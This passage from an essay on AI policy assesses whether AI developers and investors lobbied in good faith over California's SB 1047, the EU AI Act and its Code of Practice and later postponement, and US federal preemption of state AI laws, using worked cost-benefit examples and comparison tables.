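Among the developers, OpenAI came closest to entrenchment. It accepted the bill's aim and said little against its requirements, but wanted to wait for the federal government. The congressional bills it endorsed would have supported a federal safety institute, access to research resources and AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a developer to write or follow a safety protocol. Until federal rules arrived, its proposal would have left the public relying on voluntary promises. In its favour, OpenAI made its argument openly, and a company could sincerely believe in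 the case for national rules.

Google's position is harder to assess, because it depends on which amendments the company wanted. Meta had a stronger argument than either, since it published the weights of its leading models and the bill might have made that impractical. Meta also objected that there were no standard tests, but this objection was weaker than it suggested, because the bill let developers design their own.

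Anthropic did most of what the duty requires. It proposed specific wording while legislators could still use it, and when they accepted only part of what it wanted, it still told the governor that the bill was probably worth having. However, its proposal was not fully equivalent to the original bill because it gave up most enforcement before a catastrophe. Such enforcement mattered most for disasters too large for any company to pay for. Anthropic had a serious reason to give it up, since regulators might have required safety measures that did not work.

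Musk supported the bill, so xAI can't be faulted for opposing it, though he also competed with OpenAI and may have had more than one reason for his support.

The investors were less honest than any of the developers. Wiener had asked a16z and Y Combinator for detailed proposals to improve the bill, and wrote in July that he had received none. a16z's later letter made some good criticisms, but it also made claims that a careful reading of the bill would have shown to be false. Y Combinator's claim about jail frightened founders and misinformed legislators about what the bill would do, which would have been wrong even if SB 1047 had been a terrible bill.

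## Lobbying over the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, two months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Critics accuse companies that disliked parts of the Act of narrowing, weakening or postponing it. The companies had to persuade several institutions, because the European Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must both approve them.

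### Whom the Act protects

The part of the Act closest to SB 1047 covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could harm health, safety or society on a large scale. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, falls into this category unless its developer shows otherwise. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the developer to test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, to assess and reduce the systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to secure the model against attack. *Recital 110* (European Commission), in the Act's preamble, lists risks that include help with building weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or escape human control. Most people harmed by such events would have no dealings with the developer.

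The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems have a wider purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, as well as safety components in transport and surgical robots. Some of these rules also protect people who are not party to the sale. For example, when an employer buys sorting software that wrongly rejects a job applicant, neither the employer nor the seller bears her loss.

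But efficiency does not fully explain what is wrong with that rejection. Suppose the software is biased against women and rejects a woman in favor of an equally qualified man. She loses a salary of €50,000 and he gains it, so a cost-benefit test may show no net loss. Her complaint is that the software treated her unfairly. Singer's view that managers should not profit from injustice explains this complaint better than Heath's theory. A company that fights the high-risk rules may therefore be doing wrong, but the charge of entrenchment fits best where the rules prevent accidents or the waste of good candidates.

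### OpenAI's white paper

In September 2022, about two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent the Commission and the Council a white paper on the draft Act. Under the draft, the developer of a general-purpose system could avoid the high-risk rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons" to think that people might misuse the system.

OpenAI objected that this would encourage developers to ignore misuse, because a company that studied it would lose the exemption. It suggested exempting developers that forbade high-risk uses, regularly assessed how people might misuse the system, and took reasonable measures in response.

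The objection was good, and OpenAI supplied wording that legislators could use. But this wording was weaker than the draft, because a developer that knew misuse was likely would still have kept its exemption if its countermeasures were reasonable. OpenAI also wrote that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk "by itself". That was defensible, but the law would also apply to GPT-3's much more capable successors.

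The US government argued against the same duties that autumn. According to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), the government warned that developers of general-purpose systems might be unable to manage the risks because they knew too little about how customers used the systems. This was a fair point about developers who publish their models for anyone to download, but a weaker one about OpenAI, which explained in its white paper that it sold access to GPT-3 through an online interface that let it vet customers and stop repeated abuse.

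OpenAI's other requests were narrower. It did not want software that helps people write job advertisements or exam questions to count as high-risk, since a person would still check the result. It also wanted to make safety improvements without a new official assessment each time. If an improvement later proved harmful, the developer would have to withdraw it and get an assessment before trying again. That proposal would probably have made users safer by letting developers fix dangerous faults sooner.

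Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, contrasted this lobbying with the company's public calls for stronger safeguards. The two positions can be consistent, since a company can want strict rules for very powerful future models and still think that a draft treats its current ones badly. A Commission source quoted by the International Business Times complained that, at a meeting, OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". That may be true of the meeting, but the white paper did offer alternatives on the points it criticized.

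### Self-regulation for foundation models

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) describe in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* how ChatGPT's popularity took EU legislators by surprise. Parliament responded by proposing duties for "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build their products. By autumn 2023, negotiators were working on a tiered system with stricter duties for more powerful models.

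In November, the governments of Germany, France and Italy came out against it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributes their change of position to pressure from their own AI companies. The main company in France was Mistral, which had opened a Brussels office that summer and put Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, in charge of EU relations. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* says that President Macron listened to O and that O played a key role in turning the French government against the rules. The German start-up Aleph Alpha lobbied its own government.

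France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models in a joint paper. Developers would publish "model cards" describing their models. According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023), they would at first face no sanctions. The governments did not want to impose untested rules, and they argued, in a passage that TechInformed quotes, that the danger comes from how people use AI systems, not from the underlying technology.

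The argument for regulating uses of AI rather than models is a good one for software that screens job applicants, since the same model might be harmless in a recipe app, but a poor one for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. A terrorist will not comply with rules on use, whereas the developer decides what the model learns and which requests it refuses.

Leaving safety to the companies that build applications would also be wasteful. Suppose 500 of them use the same model, and each would have to spend €20,000 to test it for dangerous abilities. Together they would spend €10 million. The developer, which knows more about how the model was trained, could do the work once for perhaps €2 million. Exempting the developer saves it €2 million but leaves everybody else paying more or going without the tests.

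The negotiators reached a deal in December. The table compares it with what OpenAI and the three governments had asked for.

| Request | Final Act |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Granted, but their developers have separate duties |
| OpenAI: do not list text and image generators as high-risk | Granted, but developers must mark AI-generated content |
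| OpenAI: no new assessment for safety improvements | Partly granted, for changes planned in the original assessment |
| OpenAI: exclude help with job advertisements and exam questions | Partly granted, through an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks |
| Governments: codes of conduct instead of binding duties | Rejected; a code is only one way to show compliance |
| Governments: no sanctions at first | Granted in part; fines became possible a year after the duties began |

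Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, called the deal a major victory for the largest technology companies. It and two allied groups wrote that the Act largely exempted general-purpose AI. That reasonably describes the rules for ordinary models, whose developers mainly have to provide documentation and respect copyright. But developers of the most capable models also have binding safety duties, which the three governments had tried to prevent.

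Corporate Europe Observatory has stronger evidence about access. Its *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) reports that 86 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with industry. Google's chief executive met three commissioners in one day. The corporate share of members of Parliament's meetings on AI was 66 percent, up from 56 percent in 2019–22.

These figures are not a record of what the companies asked for, and officials writing technical rules need to talk to the people who build the technology. Spending is even harder to interpret, because organizations in the EU Transparency Register, the official list of lobbyists, declare one annual total for all their EU lobbying rather than a separate amount for the AI Act. The meetings do support the complaint about political equality, since the people whom a dangerous model might harm had far fewer chances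 to be heard.

### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties for general-purpose models only in broad terms, so the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write a more detailed code. More than 1,000 people took part in the consultations. The experts published the Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and just over three weeks before the duties took effect. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

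Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also expected them to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

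Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, as saying that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. It considered other parts of the Code harmful to innovation and called the copyright chapter an overreach.

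Refusing to sign the Code is different from opposing the law. Meta still has to assess and reduce the systemic risks of any model the Act covers, and must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it has done so. Similarly, a battery company that uses its own fire test instead of the official one does not harm its neighbours if its test is as good. Meta's refusal would matter more if its own methods were weaker than the Code's, or if the Commission had too few staff to check them.

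Kaplan's complaint about scope could also be legitimate. Elected legislators approved the Act, whereas experts wrote the Code, and a company may object if the experts add duties that the legislators left out. But a serious objection should name the measures that go too far, so that others can compare them with the Act, and Kaplan's brief statement named none.

Meta's earlier lobbying more closely resembles opposition to a law, because it could have changed the Code for everyone. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to innovation. The group's report, as summarized in Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*, claims that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI also had privileged access to the drafting.

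All four of those companies later signed the Code. If they had first persuaded the experts to remove useful safeguards, they would have done more harm than a company that refused to sign the Code but did not try to weaken it. Their privileged access makes a signature weak evidence of good conduct, though it does not prove that they had safeguards removed. xAI deserves some credit for its partial signature, since it accepted the chapter that does most to protect outsiders from catastrophes.

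### Requests for a pause

A week before the Code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapped with other EU laws. Trade associations, including CCIA, had made similar requests. The companies wanted the pause to cover both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but the case for delay was much stronger for high-risk systems.

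Companies usually comply with EU product rules by following technical standards, which turn a general duty, such as making a system accurate, into specific tests, but the standards for high-risk systems were not ready. A small manufacturer that had to comply without them might have paid consultants to guess what the law required, then paid again when the standards arrived.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models were in a better position. The Code's delay was a good reason to give them a few more months, but the Act in effect already did, because the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. The Commission also acknowledged that signatories might need time to carry out some measures. A two-year pause would have freed these developers from binding duties until August 2027, while capabilities were improving quickly. The companies proposed no temporary safeguard in return.

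The Commission rejected the request at first, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. In November, however, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) gave two main reasons for the postponement. The technical standards were late, and many member states had not yet appointed the authorities and testing bodies the Act required. The Commission estimated that the whole package would save €297 million to €433 million. It did not carry out a full impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no options worth comparing.

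That argument is hard to accept. The Commission could have compared the delay with a shorter one, or with keeping a few basic duties in the meantime. The savings come to less than €1 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents, so extra harm of more than about €1 per person would outweigh them. This comparison is rough, because the Commission did not quantify benefits such as clearer rules, and rules that nobody can properly apply may not prevent much harm. Even so, an estimate of savings alone cannot justify a delay.

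The Commission based its case partly on consultations that drew more than 1,200 responses in 2025, and on many private meetings. It found broad support for simpler rules. Companies have more reason to answer such consultations than people who might be refused a loan by a flawed system, so support among respondents is weak evidence of what the public wanted.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it postpones them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Pearce notes that the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Parliament approved the regulation by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and it has been in force since 27 July 2026.

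Legislators made the proposal stricter in several ways. The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards. Companies often help write these standards, so those that wanted more time would have had a reason to work slowly. The final law sets fixed dates instead. The Commission had also wanted to end companies' duty to register systems that are used in a high-risk area but that the companies have judged not to be high-risk. The final law keeps a simpler version of this duty, which lets outsiders see who has claimed the exemption.

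The law also bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, known as "nudification" apps, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban, which applies from December 2026, followed a scandal over Musk's chatbot Grok, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It also covers systems not designed for this purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. The ban is a clear example of a corrective rule, because the person in the picture is neither the app's customer nor its maker. Not all of the law is therefore a concession to industry.

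Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry found the EU's wider simplification drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) criticizes the postponement in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that legislators bought time instead of fixing it. If she is right, companies have good reason to oppose the rules, but they should ask for better ones. A delay leaves the public without protection now and the companies with the same excessive duties later.

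### When delay becomes entrenchment

A company that asks for only the time needed to solve a real problem is not entrenching a market failure. By this test, the delay to the high-risk rules was at least partly justified, because the standards were late, as the companies that asked for a pause could fairly point out. How much of the delay was necessary depends on how soon the standards could have been ready, which was uncertain in 2025.

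If a company's experts slowed the work on a standard, the company cannot fairly cite the missing standard as a reason for delay. It would have a much better claim to good faith if it had lent its engineers to finish the standard sooner.

Some effects of this delay will also outlast it. Under the Act, a high-risk system already on sale when the rules start can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. The new law makes clear that this exemption covers every later copy of the same model. Suppose a company starts selling software for sorting job applications to private employers in November 2027. Without the delay, the software would have had to meet the rules from the first day. Now the company could sell it for years without meeting them if it avoids major changes. Many companies will lose the exemption fairly soon, because they update their software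 often.

An honest request for delay would therefore include terms for products released in the meantime. The companies could have proposed that anything sold during the pause would have to comply within a year of the rules taking effect. This would have given them time to prepare without creating a permanent exemption.

### Governments that share a company's aim

Lobbyists for AI companies often wanted the same things as some governments. Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in 2023. The US government criticized the draft Act in 2022. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US mission in Brussels later sent the Commission a letter against the Code. EU leaders began calling for simpler legislation before the companies published their letter about a pause.

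This makes it harder to hold the companies responsible for the outcome. A government may have its own reasons, such as wanting European AI companies to be able to compete with American ones, and might have taken the same position without any lobbying. Elected leaders are also entitled to decide how much risk their citizens should accept. If Mistral gave French ministers accurate information and they agreed with it, the ministers bear most of the responsibility for what France then did.

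A government's support does not show that a risk is acceptable, because the government may also leave part of the loss to people outside the country. Suppose a model would bring France €1 billion in wages, taxes and profits but impose an expected loss of €20 billion, spread evenly over the world's population. France has less than 1 percent of the world's people, so its share of the loss would be about €170 million. A French government that considered only its own citizens would want the model released without safeguards.

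The EU as a whole has about 5.5 percent of the world's people, so its share of the loss would be about €1.1 billion, slightly more than the gain. It would therefore have reason to object, though it would still ignore most of the harm. This is an argument for making such rules at the EU level or higher. It also means that a company cannot excuse itself by saying that its own government agreed, since that government does not represent most of the people in danger.

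The excuse is even weaker if the company created the agreement. Hiring a former minister is legal, and he may know how to explain a technical problem to his old colleagues. But if ministers listened to him because of who he was, the company gained influence over the law that other citizens did not have. Singer and Ron's objection to overpowering influence then applies, even if everything he told the ministers was true.

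### The five questions

The answers differ by episode, because each involved a different rule.

| | External risk? | Rule worth its cost? | Equivalent offered? | Truthful? | Effect on outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | Small for GPT-3, larger for its successors | Doubtful; the high-risk rules suited general models badly | Partly | No clear falsehood | Possibly; the final Act met several requests |
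| Mistral and Aleph Alpha, 2023 | Yes, from the most capable models | Probably | No, if they wanted what their governments proposed | Unclear | They helped to win over governments, but binding duties survived |
| Meta's refusal, 2025 | Yes, from the most capable models | Probably | Unclear; it must still comply by other means | Too vague to check | Little; the Code went ahead |
| Pause for general-purpose models, 2025 | Yes, from the most capable models | Probably | No | The Code really was late | None on the start date |
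| Pause for high-risk systems, 2025 | Partly; many of the rules protect rights | Uncertain until standards are ready | No | The standards really were late | Possibly; legislators granted a shorter delay |

Mistral came closest to entrenchment. It opposed binding duties for foundation models in 2023, and in 2025 it asked for a pause that would have suspended them. It had reason to worry about competing with much larger American companies, since safety tests cost a small developer about as much as a large one. That worry would have justified asking for public help with testing or an exemption for less capable models, but not for removing the duties from the most dangerous ones. Mistral failed both times and later signed the Code, so it probably did little lasting damage to the rules for general-purpose models.

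OpenAI has a better lobbying record in the EU than in California. In 2022 it criticized specific provisions of the AI Act and suggested replacements, and acting on at least one of its criticisms would have improved the law.

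## The campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws

When OpenAI asked California to abandon SB 1047, it argued that Congress should regulate the most capable models instead. Since 2025, much of the industry has also asked Congress to stop the states from making their own rules. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can bar the states from regulating a whole subject. Both are called preemption. Whether a company that asks for preemption is entrenching a market failure depends on what Congress would put in place of the state laws.

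### Four kinds of preemption

A federal floor sets a minimum standard and lets states be stricter. A federal ceiling sets a standard that states may not exceed. It may be as protective as the state laws it replaces, or less protective. Congress could also ban state rules without making any of its own.

Suppose the states require the safeguard from the earlier example, which costs $30 million and saves outsiders $100 million in expected losses. Differences between the state laws add $10 million in paperwork. A weaker federal rule would only make developers publish their safety plans, which would cost $5 million and save outsiders $20 million. Figures in the table are in millions of dollars.

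| Federal proposal | Losses prevented | Cost to companies | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor that leaves the state laws in place | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Ceiling that requires the same safeguard | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Weaker ceiling | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Ban on state rules with no federal rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The equivalent ceiling is the best option, so a company could ask for it in good conscience. The weaker ceiling would bring back most of the risk that the states had removed, and the ban on state laws would bring back all of it. The equivalent ceiling would save companies only the paperwork, so they would save more from either of the other two.

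These figures cover a single year. Over a longer period, a floor has the advantage that a state can respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress. Congress could reduce the delay under a ceiling by letting an agency update the rule or by giving the ceiling an expiry date. A ceiling that matches today's state laws may also be weaker than the laws states are about to pass, and a company may want preemption because it expects those laws.

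### From a moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December, Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill and failed again.

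President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal move towards preemption since then. It argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) that such an order can discourage states from passing laws but cannot repeal existing ones.

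In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override state laws it considered too burdensome. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in June. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) presents the draft as a response to that request. For three years, the bill would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models. The consumer group Public Citizen objected in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) that this would leave oversight largely to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections.

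The two sponsors revised the draft for seven weeks and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to their announcement on the press release site Capitol Releases, the bill would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would override state law only on the catastrophic risks it covers. States could still make rules on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI.

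This change won over some critics. The advocacy group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft because it would have blocked even mild state transparency rules, but endorsed the new bill, according to another release on Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, also had concerns about the draft but called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from setting stricter rules, but its own requirements are fairly strict. It would require audits, which California's SB 53 does not, so the largest developers would have more obligations under the federal bill than under the California law it would displace. A company that supported the bill would not be entrenching a market failure, unless it expected the states to pass something much stronger soon.

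*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text by mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether its requirements would be stricter or weaker than those of the state laws.

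The newest proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would set federal minimum standards and leave stronger state laws in place. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced the outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between state laws to persist but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight have become more likely. President Trump can veto what the new Congress passes, so any national rule will probably need support from both parties.

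### Calls for federal rules

The 2025 moratorium is the clearest case of entrenchment. That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing rules against serious dangers for ten years, without requiring the companies to do anything for the public in return. Some supporters hoped that Congress would write national rules in the meantime, but the bill did not require it to.

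OpenAI's record is harder to defend in the United States than in Europe. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new federal agency should license the most powerful models. In August 2024 the company cited the need for federal rules as its main reason for opposing SB 1047. Less than seven months later, it proposed to the White House a voluntary partnership with the government that would give participating companies relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".

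Altman may have changed his mind for good reasons, since licensing could have proved slower than he expected and Chinese developers had become stronger competitors. But when a company asks a state to wait for Congress and then asks Congress for a voluntary scheme, granting both requests leaves the public with no binding rule at either level.

In the same month as OpenAI, Google asked the White House to override state rules on frontier models. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times in June 2025 that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt, and that Congress should instead require developers to disclose their safety practices. He accepted that this requirement could then replace state laws.

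Companies' incentives depend heavily on whether the federal rule or the preemption comes first. While state laws are in force, companies have a reason to accept a federal rule, because it would spare them from complying with differing state laws. Once Congress has banned state laws, companies have what they wanted and would gain by defeating any later federal bill. A company that sincerely wants national rules should therefore ask for the rule and the preemption in the same bill.

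The companies' lobbying reports are little help in judging their sincerity. For 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. These totals cover every subject from taxes to chips, and the companies do not have to disclose which side of a bill they were on. The companies, their executives and their investors have spent more on elections, and that spending is easier to interpret.

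### The RAISE Act and its sponsor

New York's RAISE Act became the main target of this spending. Assembly member Alex Bores wrote it with Senator Andrew Gounardes, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the original version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The RAISE Act requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

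Bores then ran for Congress. Leading the Future, a super PAC network backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, had named him as its first target. The network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna are also among the network's biggest donors.

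A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to it in February 2026. In the June Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Defeating Bores could keep a likely opponent of preemption out of Congress and warn other state legislators that writing a law like the RAISE Act might end their careers, though it could not repeal the act itself. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), Stan writes that one of the industry committees' aims is to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules. Such deterrence harms the public even when it affects no particular bill, because frightened legislators decide not to propose some laws, and those decisions leave no record.

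Some of the advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a software company that supplies the US immigration authorities, rather than for his views on AI. Voters could reasonably care about that job, but the donors were paying to influence AI policy. An advertisement that hides why its sponsors object to a candidate gives voters no information about the RAISE Act, so Madison's argument that competing interests help the public to hear all sides does not support such advertising.

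Leading the Future also made its spending hard to follow. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the Intercept, which found that the network had passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Even if it was legal, the practice made it harder for citizens to learn who was trying to influence their vote, which is close to what Ron and Singer call duplicitous exclusion.

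Meta set up its own political committees, putting $20 million into one for California elections and creating another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for races in other states. Electing state legislators who do not want to regulate AI would serve some of the same purposes as preemption, since they would not pass the laws that preemption is meant to override.

The argument from political equality applies to any large donor, including Public First, which spent nearly twice as much as its rival in this race. Néron's argument gives no reason to object to that spending, because it did not aim to preserve a market failure. People in one New York district heard about Bores mostly from these two networks, whose money came from the industry he wanted to regulate. The Intercept put their combined spending on him at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of everything they spent in the primaries.

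### The November elections

The industry's money achieved little in the November elections. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive general election was in support of the Republican Darline Graham, who lost the South Carolina Senate race to Annie Andrews. Estimates of the AI money supporting Graham range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. According to Stan, most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races lost, and Leading the Future had just over $20 million left. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

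In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), the writer Molly White counted twelve competitive races that had drawn money from crypto or AI committees and had a winner by the morning after the vote. The side the committees supported lost nine of them. Most of that money came from the crypto industry, so the count is weaker evidence about AI committees than its size suggests.

Public First also had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against the Colorado Republican Gabe Evans, who lost his seat. But the network also spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary to help Rhett Marques, who later lost to the Democratic incumbent.

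A network can report a high success rate by supporting candidates who are sure to win. White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the AI and crypto committees' wins included races their candidates were always going to win. A legislator in a safe seat may still be grateful for the money, so such donations could affect votes on preemption without affecting any election.

These results do not show how much the committees changed the chances of a federal law. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger about data centres, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. The clearest effect may be on other politicians. Legislators considering a bill like the RAISE Act already knew that Bores had lost, and since November they also know that several candidates won despite AI money spent against them.

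### One rule or fifty

The companies' main argument for preemption is the cost of complying with different state laws. For the most capable models, that cost is still small. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on these models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Where the laws differ, a company can often satisfy them all by following the strictest. California's SB 53 generally allows 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. A developer that reports the urgent incidents within 24 hours and all others within 72 meets both sets of deadlines.

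Suppose complying with one state AI law costs a developer $5 million a year, and each further law adds $500,000 for extra forms and legal advice. Three laws then cost $6 million a year, and replacing them with a single federal rule would save the developer $1 million a year. With ten such developers, the total saving would be $10 million a year. But if the federal rule were weaker and raised the yearly chance of a $50 billion catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points, the added expected loss would cancel that saving.

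If all fifty states passed similar laws, a single rule would save the ten developers $245 million a year, and it would take an extra half a percentage point of risk to cancel that saving. The argument for uniformity therefore becomes stronger as more states act. It would be stronger still if two states made contradictory demands, because a company could not satisfy both by following the stricter law. But the best remedy in every case is an equivalent ceiling. High compliance costs do not justify banning state rules without a federal rule to replace them, unless the state laws cost more than they save.

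Supporters of preemption often argue on behalf of small companies. Start-ups do have trouble keeping track of fifty laws on hiring software or chatbots, but the frontier laws apply only to the largest developers, so they do not burden start-ups with paperwork. The FRONTIER Act is similarly narrow. One of its sponsors, Scott Franklin, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill concerns only a "handful of companies".

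A better argument for national rules is that each state ignores effects outside its borders. About 12 percent of Americans live in California. If a safeguard saves the country $100 million, Californians receive about $12 million. If it costs $30 million and Californian companies and their workers bear half of that, the state would lose about $3 million by requiring it. A legislature that considered only its own residents would reject the rule, even though it would bring the country a net benefit of $70 million.

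A state can also regulate too much. New Yorkers make up about 6 percent of the population, so they would receive $6 million of the same $100 million. If the safeguard cost $130 million and New Yorkers paid only 3 percent of that, or about $4 million, their legislature would have reason to require it, although the country as a whole would lose $30 million.

These spillovers are a good reason for Congress to set the standard, as an honest company could say, but not for it to ban state rules without setting one, because then no government would take account of the danger. They also give some support to a floor, meaning a national minimum that states can exceed. If the main problem is that states protect outsiders too little, a floor solves it, and a ceiling is needed only to stop states from imposing wasteful rules on companies elsewhere.

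### Competition with China

Another argument for preemption is that state laws would help China overtake the United States. If American companies are more careful than Chinese ones, or if a Chinese lead would threaten other countries, slowing American developers could increase the risk that the laws are supposed to reduce. This is a second-best argument, like the battery company's claim that fire tests would lead people to buy dangerous generators, and it should be checked in the same way.

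Whether state laws would hurt the United States in a race with another country depends on how much they slow developers down. If a company spends $10 billion a year on AI, spending $5 million of that on complying with state laws takes up 0.05% of its budget. Requiring developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents is very unlikely to decide the race. Some rules may even help the United States, because a developer that has to protect its models against theft is less likely to lose them to a foreign government.

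Delays to releases would matter more. The Senate draft would let the government block a model, and American developers could lose months if officials used this power often. The argument about China is therefore stronger against some federal proposals than against the state laws that companies want to remove. A company that accepts this argument should worry at least as much about a strict federal law as about a patchwork of mild state laws.

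Chinese developers may also escape an American law. A state can require any company that offers a model to its residents to follow the same rules, but it would struggle to punish a developer in Beijing, and anyone can download a Chinese model whose weights are public. Congress has more power than a state to deal with this weakness, for example through trade rules. But the weakness does not justify letting American developers impose similar risks. Regulating them would still reduce the total risk, just as cleaning up half of the factories on a river makes the water safer even if the other half are in another country.

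### The charge against Anthropic

Critics have accused Anthropic of supporting regulation to hurt its competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, claimed in October 2025 that the company was pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Such regulation may cost Anthropic less than its rivals, because it already has a detailed safety policy. The company could also gain customers if the public began choosing between AI companies partly on safety.

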